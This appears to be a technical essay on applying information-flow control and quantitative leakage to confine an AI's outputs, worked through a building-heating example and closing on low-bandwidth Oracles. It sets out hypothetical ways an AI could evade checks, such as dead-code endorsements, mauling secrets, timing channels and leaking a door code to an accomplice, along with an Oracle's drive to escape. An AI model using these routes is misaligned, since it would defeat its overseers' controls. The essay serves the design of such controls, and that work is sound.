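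The method can express any property that depends only on the typed actions, their arguments, the events and the recorded state, such as which files the AI may read, which tools it may call and where it may send money. It cannot express truthfulness or freedom from manipulation, because these depend on what a message means. "The boiler is safe" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, even though the action, text and recipient are the same. A policy could ban messages or restrict them to a fixed list, but it couldn't determine whether a permitted message would mislead its reader.

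A policy on boundary events also differs from noninterference. For example, a policy that allows the AI to send lock commands only between 8 am and 10 pm is a trace property. A verified system would satisfy it whatever the AI did, but the AI would still decide whether the door was locked at noon.

A policy that forbids lock commands altogether comes closer but, like a frame condition, it covers only the AI's direct effects. The AI could still use permitted valve commands to trigger the safety rule that unlocks an overheating flat. Effect exclusivity doesn't rule this out, because those commands pass through the interface.

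Both properties require a proof that covers every sequence of actions the AI could choose. An engineer could therefore extend the method through self-composition, by giving two copies of the software different arbitrary actions and proving that the lock receives the same commands in both. The formal model would have to include the safety rule and the flat's temperature as well as the agent's software, and with the safety rule in place the proof would correctly fail.

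## Declassification and endorsement as rules for permitted influence

An AI output that affected nothing would be useless, so a workable policy has to permit some influence. A policy can do this by labeling the designated variables untrusted, as the engineer did with `valve`. This works as long as nothing trusted reads them. But a boiler schedule has to depend on each flat's heat use, so label creep would soon make the schedule untrusted too.

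*Downgrading* is a deliberate exception to the flow rules. Declassification is downgrading for secrets. A password checker needs it, because even the answer "wrong password" reveals something about the password. Endorsement is downgrading for untrusted data, which a verifier appears to do when it approves an AI output. Programs that downgrade generally violate noninterference, so researchers have proposed several weaker guarantees for them.

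### Four questions about an exception

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort these guarantees by four questions: what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A policy that addresses only one of these can fail. Suppose a shop may log up to four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase. This rule limits what the shop releases but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker who chooses different digits each time can learn all 16 after four purchases.

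Sabelfeld and Sands suggest that the same questions apply to endorsement. For the heating controller, the answers might be:

| Question | Rule for the AI's set-point |
|---|---|
| What? | The boiler schedule may depend on whether the set-point is above 18.5 °C, but on nothing else about it. |
| Who? | Untrusted data may not influence the decision to endorse. |
| Where? | The set-point may reach the valve only through a checker. |
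| When? | The building endorses a set-point only after it passes the check, and at most once an hour. |

### Limiting what an output can affect

Mathematically, the rule about the boiler divides the set-points, numbered from 0 to 15 as before, into two groups, 0 to 7 and 8 to 15. The boiler must behave identically for any two set-points in the same group. Noninterference is the special case in which all 16 set-points are in one group.

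Sabelfeld and Myers introduced *delimited release* in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*. It lets a programmer specify the groups with expressions called *escape hatches*. Here the escape hatch is `setpoint > 7`. In integrity terms, a program satisfies delimited release if it produces the same trusted results from any two starting memories that agree on every trusted variable and on the value of every escape hatch.

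The definition uses the value of the escape hatch at the start of the run, which prevents a trick called *laundering*. Suppose the AI also picks a fan speed, which the boiler should not depend on, and the program is

`setpoint := fan; boiler := endorse(setpoint > 7)`

The endorsement looks like the permitted one, but the program has overwritten the set-point with the fan speed. This violates delimited release, because two starting memories with the same set-point and with fan speeds of 3 and 12 give the escape hatch the same value but lead to different boiler values.

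Delimited release doesn't restrict where the release happens, however. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, h is secret, l is public and the program is

`if true then l := h * h else l := declassify(h * h)`

The first branch always runs and releases h² without declaring it. The program still satisfies delimited release, because the definition collects escape hatches from the whole program, including code that never runs. This would be a serious weakness if an AI wrote the program, since the AI could give itself permission by putting an endorsement in dead code. The engineer should therefore write the list of escape hatches separately.

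A rule can also easily permit more influence than intended. If a boiler may depend on a checksum of the AI's plan, and every possible plan has a different checksum, then the boiler may depend on the plan in any way at all. The same problem arises for secrets when a policy permits releasing a hashed password. Delimited release treats the password itself as released if no other password has the same hash, even if recovering the password from the hash would be impractical.

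### Robust declassification

An AI output can also affect which secrets a system reveals, even if the AI never learns them. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give the one-line example

`p := u * s`

where p is public, s is secret and u is untrusted. If u is 0, then p is 0 and reveals nothing. An attacker who changes u to 1 makes p equal to s. In the heating example, s could be 1 when the tenant is at home, p an entry in a log that everyone in the building can read, and u a setting that the AI controls. The AI could then decide whether the neighbours find out when the tenant is away.

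*Robust declassification* requires that an active attacker, who can change untrusted data, learn no more than a passive one, who only observes. Type systems enforce it by allowing declassification only where untrusted data affects neither the released value nor the decision to release it.

A password checker fails this test because the guess is untrusted and affects the answer. The usual solution is to endorse the guess first. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a version of the property for such programs, *qualified robustness*, which treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything. This can make an analysis count a declared release as possible when it could never happen, and the analysis may then miss a real leak of the same secret elsewhere.

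### Transparent endorsement and the sealed-bid auction

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) uses a sealed-bid auction to show that endorsing a value can itself be dangerous. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer they both trust. Suppose Alice bids £100.

1. Alice's bid has a label that prevents anyone from reading it until both bidders agree.
2. The auctioneer endorses the bid, so that Alice can't change it afterwards.
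3. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he submits "Alice's bid plus £1". The labels permit this, because Bob's bid is as secret as hers.
4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid, which is £101.
5. The auctioneer declassifies both bids, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin.

*Mauling* means changing data in a way that depends on information one can't read. Kanniwadi and Myers point out that a Unix process with permission to write to a file but not read it can append to the file or blank out parts of it. Some encryption schemes also let an attacker turn an encrypted number into an encryption of a related number without learning either number.

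Cecchetti and colleagues locate the mistake in step 4. Their rule, *transparent endorsement*, lets a system endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Making the bids less secret, so that Alice may read her own bid and Bob may read his, fixes the problem. Bob's bid can then no longer contain information about Alice's, because that would be an ordinary flow from her secrets to him.

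An AI that writes programs could also maul data it cannot read. Suppose its program sets the valve to the last digit of the tenant's door code. The AI has never read the door code, and the checker confirms only that the result is between 0 and 15. If the checker endorses the result and the building releases it to the valve, anyone who can measure the temperature may learn the digit. Transparent endorsement would block this because the result contains a secret the AI could not read.

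*Nonmalleable information flow* combines robust declassification with transparent endorsement. In the simplest version of the type system that enforces it, each value belongs to one of four classes:

| | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | needs no downgrading | the program may declassify it |
| Untrusted | the program may endorse it | the program may do neither |

Data that is both secret and untrusted has to remain both. The digit of the door code is one example, and Bob's bid was another.

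### A checkpoint between the AI and the valve

The third rule for the heating controller was that the set-point may reach the valve only through a checker. The AI may affect the checker and the checker may affect the valve, but the AI may not affect the valve directly. Ordinary labels can't express this rule because their permitted flows are transitive. *Intransitive noninterference* can express it, and Sabelfeld and Sands classify it as a policy about where information flows.

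Rushby's motivating example is an encryption device. Messages enter the device as plain text. Their contents must pass through an encryption unit, while their headers go through a bypass so that the network can read the addresses. The input side has to affect the output side, but only through those two components.

The ordinary purge deletes every command from the AI. In any building where the AI is useful, this changes the valve's position, so no such building satisfies the ordinary definition. Following earlier work by Haigh and Young, Rushby uses a modified purge that deletes a command only if nobody could legitimately have passed on its influence.

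To purge a sequence for a particular observer, work backwards from the last command and keep a set S of parties, which at first contains only the observer. At each command:

- If the party that gave the command may directly affect some member of S, keep the command and add that party to S.
- Otherwise, delete the command.

Every party may affect itself. Write P*(w) for what remains of the sequence w. The system is secure for the observer if

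out(w) = out(P*(w)) for every sequence w.

A small model of the heating system has two variables, the AI's latest proposal r and the valve's set-point v. Its two commands are propose(x), which the AI uses to set r to x, and check, which the checker uses to copy r into v if r is between 15 and 22.5 °C. Suppose the sequence is propose(21), check, propose(17), and the valve is the observer.

| Command, last first | S before this step | Result |
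|---|---|---|
| propose(17) | {valve} | Delete, because the AI may not affect the valve directly |
| check | {valve} | Keep, and add the checker to S |
| propose(21) | {valve, checker} | Keep, because the AI may affect the checker |

The purged sequence is propose(21), check. The valve ends at 21 °C after either sequence, as the definition requires. If a wiring fault also sent each proposal straight to the valve, the valve would end at 17 °C after the full sequence and 21 °C after the purged one. This difference would reveal the violation.

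The proof method needs only one change, which is to replace ordinary step consistency with Rushby's *weak step consistency*. The check command fails the ordinary condition because two states can have the same v, and so look the same to the observer, but hold different proposals. The weak condition considers only states that also look the same to whoever gives the command. The checker reads r, so the two states must have the same r, and check then gives them the same v. The AI's command doesn't change v, so this model passes. Rushby verified the theorem behind the method by machine, and the seL4 proof that Barthe lists is also of intransitive noninterference.

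The definition has a flaw. *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) argues that whatever one party knows about the others should follow from the combined knowledge of the parties that can affect it. The modified purge doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two AIs each have a separate checker, and both checkers control the same boiler. The purge keeps both AIs' proposals in their original order, so the boiler's behavior may depend on which AI acted first, even though the checkers couldn't work this out by pooling what they know. Proofs that use Rushby's conditions on single steps avoid the problem, because those conditions guarantee a stricter property.

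Intransitive noninterference also doesn't require the checker to do anything useful, so a checker that approved every proposal without examining it would satisfy the policy. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediate components must do is a separate problem.

### Matching every attacker with a weaker one

The original definition of nonmalleable information flow is rather complicated. For robust declassification, it compares four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks. It also relies on recording each downgrade as an event, so it depends partly on how the program is written as well as on what the program does.

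Kanniwadi and Myers replace it with an idea from cryptography, the *real-ideal paradigm*. They describe a realistic attacker and a weaker, ideal one, and call a program secure if the extra power is of no use:

for every real attacker R there is an ideal attacker I such that the program behaves the same with I as with R.

"Behaves the same" covers the program's trusted outputs and anything the attacker reveals. Letting the real attacker read a variable that is always 42 does no harm, because an ideal attacker who can't read the variable could also announce 42. If the variable held a secret, no ideal attacker could match the real one.

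The real attacker can read every public variable and change every untrusted one, before and after each command, and can maul. Each security property is a different restriction on the ideal attacker:

| Property | Can the ideal attacker change untrusted data? | Can it read public data during the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | No | Yes |
| Transparent endorsement | Yes, but without mauling | No |
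| Nonmalleable information flow | Yes, but without mauling | Yes |

In the auction, an ideal Bob can't always bid exactly £1 more than Alice, because he would have to choose his bid without knowing hers. The program `p := u * s` fails robust declassification because an ideal attacker can't change u from 0 and so never learns s.

This approach also deals neatly with incompetent attackers. Consider the program

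`if s = 1 then p := u1 else p := 1 - u2`

where u1 and u2 are untrusted and start at 0. A passive attacker learns s, because p is 0 when s is 1 and 1 otherwise. An attacker who changes u1 to 1 makes p equal to 1 either way and learns nothing. The original definition needs extra conditions to disregard such self-defeating attacks. Under the new one, the passive attacker already knows s and can imitate anyone who knows less.

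Their soundness theorem covers programs that pass a type checker for nonmalleable information flow. It shows that every real attack on such a program is equivalent to one by an attacker who can do only two things: supply a value for a variable the program is about to endorse, and read the result of a declassification. Such a program satisfies robust declassification if it contains no endorsements, transparent endorsement if it contains no declassifications, and noninterference if it contains neither.

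Suppose the heating controller contains one endorsement and no declassifications. By the theorem, even if the AI can rewrite every untrusted variable between any two commands, it has no more power over the lock than an AI that only picks a number each time the endorsement runs. An engineer looking for ways the AI could affect trusted variables can therefore concentrate on that one line. Supporters of information-flow control have long recommended auditing only the downgrades, and Kanniwadi and Myers formally justify this advice.

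The theorem has a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant. The theorem is termination-insensitive, so the AI might still be able to stop the program. It also assumes that the attacker's powers stay the same throughout the run, so it doesn't cover an AI that gains permissions partway through.

### A verifier as an endorser

*Checked endorsement*, from *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011), is the closest formal counterpart to a verifier. It makes a value trusted only if a test passes. The test must not depend on untrusted data other than the values being endorsed. In one example, the type system rejects a program that endorses u if u equals u′, because the attacker controls both and can make the test pass at will.

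If an AI supplied both a heating plan and the temperature limit for checking it, passing the check would be little evidence that the plan is safe. The specification and the world model should therefore come from a trusted source. The AI may still write the proof that its plan is safe, provided the system endorses the plan and the proof together and a trusted program checks the proof.

But even a perfect verifier lets the AI choose among acceptable outputs. All 16 set-points pass the temperature check, so the checker forwards each one unchanged, and the valve moves to the same position as if the AI were wired to it directly. Kanniwadi and Myers's theorem doesn't limit this choice, because their weaker attacker may still supply any value at an endorsement. Endorsement in LLMbda has a similar effect on integrity, but Garby and colleagues prove that it leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact.

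A stricter check that passed only set-points from 18 to 21 °C would leave the AI seven options. If the building falls back to 16 °C when a proposal fails, the AI has an eighth, because it can get 16 °C by proposing something unacceptable. Any check on the output itself that some outputs fail also breaks the rule that untrusted data may not influence the decision to endorse. Information theory can measure the AI's remaining choice in bits.

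### What happens after endorsement

Endorsement can also permit effects that nobody considered when approving the output. Consider again the safety rule that unlocks the door of an overheating flat, which the compiler rejected because `valve` was untrusted. Now suppose the engineer endorses the set-point before using it and labels `valve` trusted:

```
target := endorse(setpoint)
valve := target
if button = 1 or valve > 14 then
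    lock := 0
else
    lock := 1
```

The compiler accepts this program because the test now reads only trusted data. The AI can still unlock the door by choosing 22.5 °C. The verifier checked that this set-point was safe for the temperature in flat A, but the endorsement made it trusted for every other purpose. Kanniwadi and Myers's theorem still holds, since an attacker who supplies 15 at the endorsement can open the door too. Auditing an endorsement therefore requires tracing the endorsed value to everything it affects, which may be most of the program.

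More specific labels would help. The auction labels already distinguish values Alice trusts from values Bob trusts, and an engineer could similarly distinguish data trusted for heating from data trusted for door access. The checker would endorse the set-point only for heating, and the lock would accept only data trusted for door access. The compiler would then reject the safety rule again, but the boiler schedule could still use the set-point.

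These labels work only where software enforces them, so they don't stop heat from reaching flat B through the wall. A building manager who approves set-points by hand is also an endorser, and labels can't determine how the manager's approval affects later decisions.

### Leaving the AI no choice

A designer could remove the AI's choice by requiring a *canonical* answer, the only output that satisfies the specification. For example, the designer could require the lowest set-point at which the world model predicts at least 19 °C in flat A all night. If a higher set-point never makes the flat colder, the checker only needs to confirm that the proposed set-point passes and the next one down fails.

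An AI that always gave the canonical answer would have no influence on the valve beyond what the specification already determined. Kanniwadi and Myers consider a similar case, an auctioneer program that endorses the bids but always returns 0. It satisfies their version of nonmalleable information flow because no attacker can affect a constant result. The original definition rejects the program because it still endorses the bids.

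Like Lampson's masking, this does not help with the set-point itself, because the building could try all 16 without the AI. Canonical answers are useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as in factorising a large number. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one list of prime factors in ascending order, and a checker can quickly confirm that the factors are prime and multiply to the right number.

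A theorem can have many acceptable proofs, but the system can often discard the proof after checking it and keep only the fact that the theorem is true. The AI's choice of steps then has no further effect, provided someone other than the AI chose the theorem.

In each case, the AI can still withhold the answer or give a wrong one, and the building then has to use its fallback. The AI can therefore choose between two outcomes, the canonical answer and the fallback. Removing that choice would require a fallback that always equals the canonical answer, and so a way to compute that answer without the AI.

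Uniqueness can also be much harder to check than acceptability. A verifier may be able to prove that a delivery plan is safe but not that no safe plan is shorter. For computer programs, the obvious canonical choice is the shortest one that meets the specification, but no algorithm can find it in general. An AI that writes software will therefore usually have a huge number of acceptable programs to choose from.

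## Measuring how much an output can carry

An AI that can choose among 8 outcomes has less influence than one that can choose among 16, but noninterference rules out both. *Quantitative information flow* measures influence in bits, so a policy can require "at most n bits" where "no flow" is unattainable. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* describes this approach as a way to tolerate small leaks. A free choice among N options carries log₂ N bits, so a choice among 16 carries 4 bits.

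### Channels

A *channel* turns inputs into outputs, possibly with some randomness. Its *channel matrix* has a row for each input and a column for each output. Each entry is the probability of that output given that input, so every row adds up to 1. If all the rows are the same, the output doesn't depend on the input and noninterference holds.

Channels can describe two quite different things about an AI output:

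- *Steering* is how many distinguishable effects the AI can select in a protected variable. The channel's input is the AI's choice and its output is the protected variable.
- *Disclosure* is how much the AI's output tells a reader about the world. The channel's input is a fact, such as whether the tenant is at home, and its output is what the reader sees.

An AI that picks set-points by tossing a coin reveals nothing about the tenant, but its choices may still affect the boiler. If the AI must instead send 21 °C when the tenant is at home and 16 °C otherwise, it cannot steer the boiler by choosing the set-point, but anyone who sees the set-point learns whether the flat is empty.

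### Three measures for one door

The door in the earlier example opens when the set-point is high, except that a random bit makes it do the opposite 1% of the time.

| Set-point | Door opens | Door stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| High | 0.99 | 0.01 |

**Shannon capacity.** The *entropy* of a variable X measures uncertainty about it in bits:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x)).

Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces this uncertainty. It depends on the *prior*, which is how likely each input is beforehand. Shannon capacity is the largest mutual information that any prior can produce. For this door, this prior makes the two set-points equally likely. An observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the set-point and has 0.08 bits left after seeing the door, so the capacity is 0.92 bits. By Shannon's coding theorem, an AI that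 used the door 1,000 times could encode a message of about 900 bits in the record of the door's movements, with very few errors.

**Min-entropy leakage** measures how much the output helps someone who gets one guess at the input. With equally likely set-points, the best guess is right 50% of the time before seeing the door and 99% of the time afterwards. The leakage is the logarithm of the ratio, log₂(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.99 bits. This measure also depends on the prior. If the set-point is high only 0.5% of the time, the best guess is "low" whatever the door does, and the leakage is zero.

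**Min-capacity.** This is the largest min-entropy leakage under any prior. It is easy to calculate, because it always equals the logarithm of the sum of the column maxima:

min-capacity = log Σ_y max_x C(x, y).

The min-capacity here is log(0.99 + 0.99) ≈ 0.99 bits. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues explain in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that min-capacity is never less than Shannon capacity. For a deterministic channel, both equal the logarithm of the number of possible outputs.

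This door satisfied nondeducibility, but the AI still has almost a full bit of influence over it. If a fair coin flip replaced the rare bit, both capacities would be zero.

A designer who wants to limit steering should use a capacity, because the AI chooses how often to send each set-point. The AI could change that pattern next month, so leakage under last month's pattern is a poor guide to what it could do.

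### Counting set-points

A channel from the set-point to a protected variable has 16 rows. Each column's maximum is at most the sum of that column, and all the entries add up to 16, so the column maxima add up to at most 16. The min-capacity is therefore at most log 16 = 4 bits.

This argument doesn't use a world model. The limit of 4 bits an hour applies to the AI's influence on the lock, flat B and the manager's decisions, even by a route that nobody has thought of. The only assumption is that the AI can't affect them except through the set-point. This is essentially Moon and Varshney's effect exclusivity, and it is much weaker than assuming that the engineers have modelled everything the set-point affects.

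Over a day the AI can send 16²⁴ = 2⁹⁶ different sequences, so it can steer by at most 96 bits. This limit holds even if the AI watches the building and reacts, because the AI can still send only 2⁹⁶ different sequences however the building behaves.

The real influence may be much smaller. In the building where only a set-point of 22.5 °C unlocks the door, the AI has at most 1 bit of influence on the lock each hour.

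### How the count grows

The count has to include every feature of the output that the AI can vary and that something else can react to. The first two rows below are designs from the discussion of endorsement: a canonical answer with a fallback, and a check that passes only seven set-points.

| What the AI can choose | Options an hour | Bits an hour | Bits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The canonical answer or the fallback | 2 | 1 | 24 |
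| Seven set-points or the fallback | 8 | 3 | 72 |
| 16 set-points | 16 | 4 | 96 |
| 16 set-points or no reply | 17 | 4.1 | 98 |
| 16 set-points, sent in any minute of the hour | 960 | 9.9 | 238 |
| A set-point or no reply, every minute | 17⁶⁰ | 245 | 5,886 |

The AI can more than double its influence by choosing the minute when it sends each set-point. The building can remove these extra bits with Lampson's masking, by holding each set-point until the hour. Refusals add little here, but they are easy to overlook. A refusal that appears in the log counts as a separate option even if the building replaces the missing reply with 18 °C.

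Retries also add options. Suppose the AI gets ten attempts to pass the check, which accepts seven set-points, and the log records how many attempts it needed. The AI can pass with any of the seven set-points on any of the ten attempts, or fail every time. That makes 71 options, or 6.1 bits, compared with 3 bits for a single attempt.

Repeated questions cause a similar problem for disclosure. Suppose an AI knows the four-digit code to the door and answers yes-or-no questions about it. Each answer can carry at most 1 bit, but how quickly the answers narrow down the code depends on the questions. Smith compares guessing a password with binary search. Ten questions of the form "is it 4071?" can distinguish only 11 cases, because every "no" rules out just one code, while ten of the form "is it above 5000?" can distinguish 1,024. Under Smith's measure, both kinds of question leak 1 bit when asked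 once, so the measure does not predict how the leaks add up. A safe budget counts every answer as a full bit and limits the total number of answers.

### Measuring what a reader gains

Shannon's measure can be badly misleading about how much a program discloses. In an example from Smith, one program publishes all of a random 64-bit secret if the secret is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes 1. Another program always publishes the last nine bits of the secret.

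| Program | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the secret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything one time in eight | 8.2 bits | 61 bits | slightly over 1 in 8 |
| Publishes the last nine bits | 9 bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |

The program that sometimes reveals the whole secret looks slightly safer under Shannon's measure. Min-entropy leakage correctly ranks it as less safe, but assumes that a reader benefits only from guessing the exact secret on the first try.

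Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, removed this assumption. A *gain function* g(w, x) gives the benefit, between 0 and 1, of making guess w when the truth is x. It can reward a guess that is close, a guess at part of the secret, or a guess within several tries. Without seeing the output, the reader's best expected gain is

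V(π) = max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x),

where π is the prior. After seeing the output, the reader can choose a different guess for each output, and the expected gain becomes

V(π, C) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x).

The *g-leakage* is log[V(π, C)/V(π)], the logarithm of the factor by which the output multiplies the expected gain.

The choice of gain function can greatly change the measured leakage. Alvim and colleagues consider a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 7% of people without it. If 1 person in 125 has cancer, the best single guess is "no cancer" even after a positive result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But finding a cancer is worth far more than correctly clearing a healthy person, and if it is worth 124 times as much, the test multiplies the expected gain by 1.83, which gives a g-leakage of 0.87 bits.

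### The Miracle theorem

A designer usually doesn't know who will read an output, what they already know or what they want. The *Miracle theorem*, from the 2012 paper, deals with all of this at once. For every prior and every gain function with values between 0 and 1, the g-leakage is at most the min-capacity:

V(π, C) ≤ V(π) × Σ_y max_x C(x, y).

The proof is short. In the formula for V(π, C), replace each entry C(x, y) with the maximum of its column, m(y). No gain is negative, so this can only increase the total. Since m(y) doesn't depend on x or w, it can come outside the inner sum and the maximum:

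V(π, C) ≤ Σ_y m(y) max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x) = V(π) × Σ_y m(y).

A yes-or-no answer can at most double a reader's expected gain, and a 4-bit set-point can multiply it by at most 16. Suppose the AI knows the code to the door and an accomplice can read the set-points. One set-point can raise the accomplice's chance of guessing the code from 1 in 10,000 to at most 16 in 10,000. Three set-points can raise it to about 41%, and four are enough to reveal the code.

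The bound also covers unexpected inferences. Alvim and colleagues borrow an example in which someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can learn his height from statistics about Lithuanian women. They prove that the capacity of the original channel limits how much it can reveal this way, whatever correlations the reader knows about. A heating log could help someone work out the tenant's health or religion, but each 4-bit entry can multiply the expected gain from doing so by at most 16.

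Learning about the reader's prior also can't improve the bound much. If the prior gives every input some probability, some gain function makes the g-leakage equal the min-capacity. The cancer example uses that gain function, and the test's column maxima do add up to 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83.

The theorem doesn't hold for gain functions with negative values. Suppose a burglar gains 1 by entering an empty flat, loses 1 by entering an occupied one, and gets 0 by staying away. If the flat is empty half the time, the best expected gain is 0. One bit that reveals whether it is empty raises the expected gain to 0.5, an increase that no factor can express because any multiple of 0 is 0. The theorem also bounds only the factor by which the expected gain grows, not the difference between the gains before and after, which is called *additive leakage*.

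A similar argument applies to steering. Suppose a set-point chosen uniformly at random causes some accident with probability p. Since p is the average over 16 set-points, the worst one causes the accident with probability at most 16p. The AI therefore can't raise the probability above 16p, even if it reacts to conditions in the building. The lock with faulty firmware, which opened after one particular sequence of four set-points, shows that an AI can reach this kind of bound. Four random set-points open the lock with probability 1 in 65,536, while an AI that knows the sequence can open it every time. This raises the probability by a factor of 65,536, or 2¹⁶, which is the most that four set-points allow because they carry 16 bits.

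Engineers could therefore use tests with random outputs to bound the effect of a deliberate choice, if the outputs are short. For a whole day of set-points the factor is 2⁹⁶, so no feasible number of tests would show that p is small enough.

### What an AI can do with what it observes

All of these limits concern what leaves the AI. One could also try to limit its influence by restricting what it can observe. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) seems to support this approach, proving that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without that information.

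Let X be the system's state beforehand, C the controller's action and X′ the state afterwards. In *open-loop* control the action doesn't depend on X. In *closed-loop* control it does, and I(X;C) measures how much information about X the controller uses. The theorem states that

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction that open-loop control can achieve from any starting distribution.

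The proof in Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones. Once the controller has settled on action c, it is applying a fixed action to a system whose state has the distribution p(x|c). That action can reduce the entropy by at most ΔH_open, so on average

H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.

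Ignoring the controller's action cannot reduce uncertainty about the final state, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Combining the two inequalities and subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|C) = I(X;C).

For example, suppose a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, and a controller can only leave the lock alone or flip it. Without a sensor, the door stays 50% likely to be locked whatever the controller does. With a perfect sensor, the controller gets 1 bit of information and can ensure the door is locked, which removes 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits of information, and the controller can remove 0.53 bits of entropy.

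The theorem limits the total reduction, not what each successive bit adds. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an introduction to the theorem, describes a game in which a computer picks a random 5-bit string and the player enters another. The computer outputs 00000 if the strings match and its own string otherwise. The player tries to minimize the output's entropy. The best blind strategy gives an entropy of 4.94 bits. Seeing one bit of the computer's string lowers this to 4.85, seeing four lowers it to 2.83, and seeing all five lowers it to zero, so the fifth bit removes 2.83 bits.

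The theorem has more serious limitations for confining an AI. Low entropy means only that the state is predictable, and a door that is always unlocked is as predictable as one that is always locked. The theorem also doesn't limit how much less predictable an AI can make a system, for example by damaging it. And if the controller has a command that unlocks the door from either position, ΔH_open is already 1 bit, so the controller can unlock the door without observing anything.

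Observing N more bits can let a system steer an outcome by more than N additional bits. Wentworth's *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?* measures steering by giving a system a random goal and calculating how much information the outcome carries about that goal. Wentworth first conjectured that the gain could be at most N bits, but then found a counterexample. Suppose a random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. A system that has to guess the password can steer the outcome by about a billionth of a bit on average, while one that has seen the password can steer it by about a million bits. Hiding the password would therefore be very effective, but only while the system has no other way to learn it. The limit from counting outputs holds in both cases. It is 1,000,050 bits, because the system sends a million-bit message and a 50-bit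 guess at the password.

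## Why few bits can have large consequences

A limit in bits restricts how many outcomes an AI can choose between, but not how much the choice matters. Suppose the building has two boilers, one of which has a dangerous fault. The manager has to shut one down tonight and keep the other running, and has no idea which is faulty. Shutting down the faulty one is worth S, and shutting down the other is worth nothing.

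If the manager tosses a coin, the expected value is S/2. If an AI correctly answers "left" or "right", it rises to S. This gain of S/2 grows with the stakes, and so does the harm from a false answer, because a manager who trusts it does S/2 worse than by tossing a coin.

| How the manager decides | Expected value | If S is £1,000 | If S is £10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | S/2 | £500 | £5 million |
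| Trusts an AI that is always right | S | £1,000 | £10 million |
| Trusts an AI that is right 90% of the time | 0.9 S | £900 | £9 million |
| Trusts an AI that is always wrong | 0 | £0 | £0 |

An AI that knows which boiler is faulty and has the manager's trust can decide with one bit whether the building gets £10 million or nothing.

### Additive leakage

The Miracle theorem limits the factor V(π, C)/V(π). Additive leakage is the difference:

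V(π, C) − V(π).

For the boilers, the additive leakage is S/2. Alvim and colleagues prove that multiplying every gain by a constant multiplies this difference by the same constant but leaves the multiplicative factor unchanged. Adding a constant to every gain leaves the difference unchanged, so additive leakage can also be used with losses, which the Miracle theorem does not cover. If the gains are sums of money, an attacker can compare the difference directly with the cost of the attack.

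In one example, 1,000 users each have a random 10-bit password. A program picks a user at random and publishes that user's name and password. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants.

| The attacker wants | Chance of success before | Chance afterwards | Factor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 passwords | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ | 2¹⁰ | less than 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ |
| Any one password | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 2¹⁰ | about 0.999 |

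The leak is 10 bits in both rows. It is useless to the first attacker and gives the second almost everything.

The difference can also mislead, because an increase from 0.000001 to 0.300001 seems far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, although both differences are 0.3. Alvim and colleagues tentatively suggest treating a leak as significant only if both the factor and the difference are large.

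Two of their results together give an upper limit on additive leakage. Suppose no single action's payoff varies by more than S from one state of the world to another. An output with N possible values can then raise the expected gain by at most

S × (1 − 1/N).

The limit is S/2 for one bit and 15/16 of S for a 4-bit set-point. The boilers are therefore the worst case for a one-bit answer, and cutting an output from 4 bits to 1 lowers the limit by less than half.

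Additive leakage is never negative, even though a false answer can do harm, because the definition assumes the reader knows the channel matrix. A manager who knew that the AI's answers about boilers were always false could act on the opposite answer and earn S every time. The loss in the last row of the boiler table comes from the manager's mistaken trust, which a calculation from the channel alone cannot include.

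### Restricting an AI to a list of answers

An *Oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that an Oracle maximises a reward, would get the most reward by escaping, and knows at least one message that would lead people to release it. If such an Oracle can send whatever message it chooses, it will send that one.

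The *low-bandwidth Oracle* can only choose from a list of answers, none of which would lead to its release. The designers could write the list by hand, or they could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages.

For example, the list might contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the question might be whose shares will do best next week. If there are n companies and the Oracle's choice ranks r-th, its reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. Escape isn't on the list, so the Oracle gets the most reward by choosing the company whose shares will do best.

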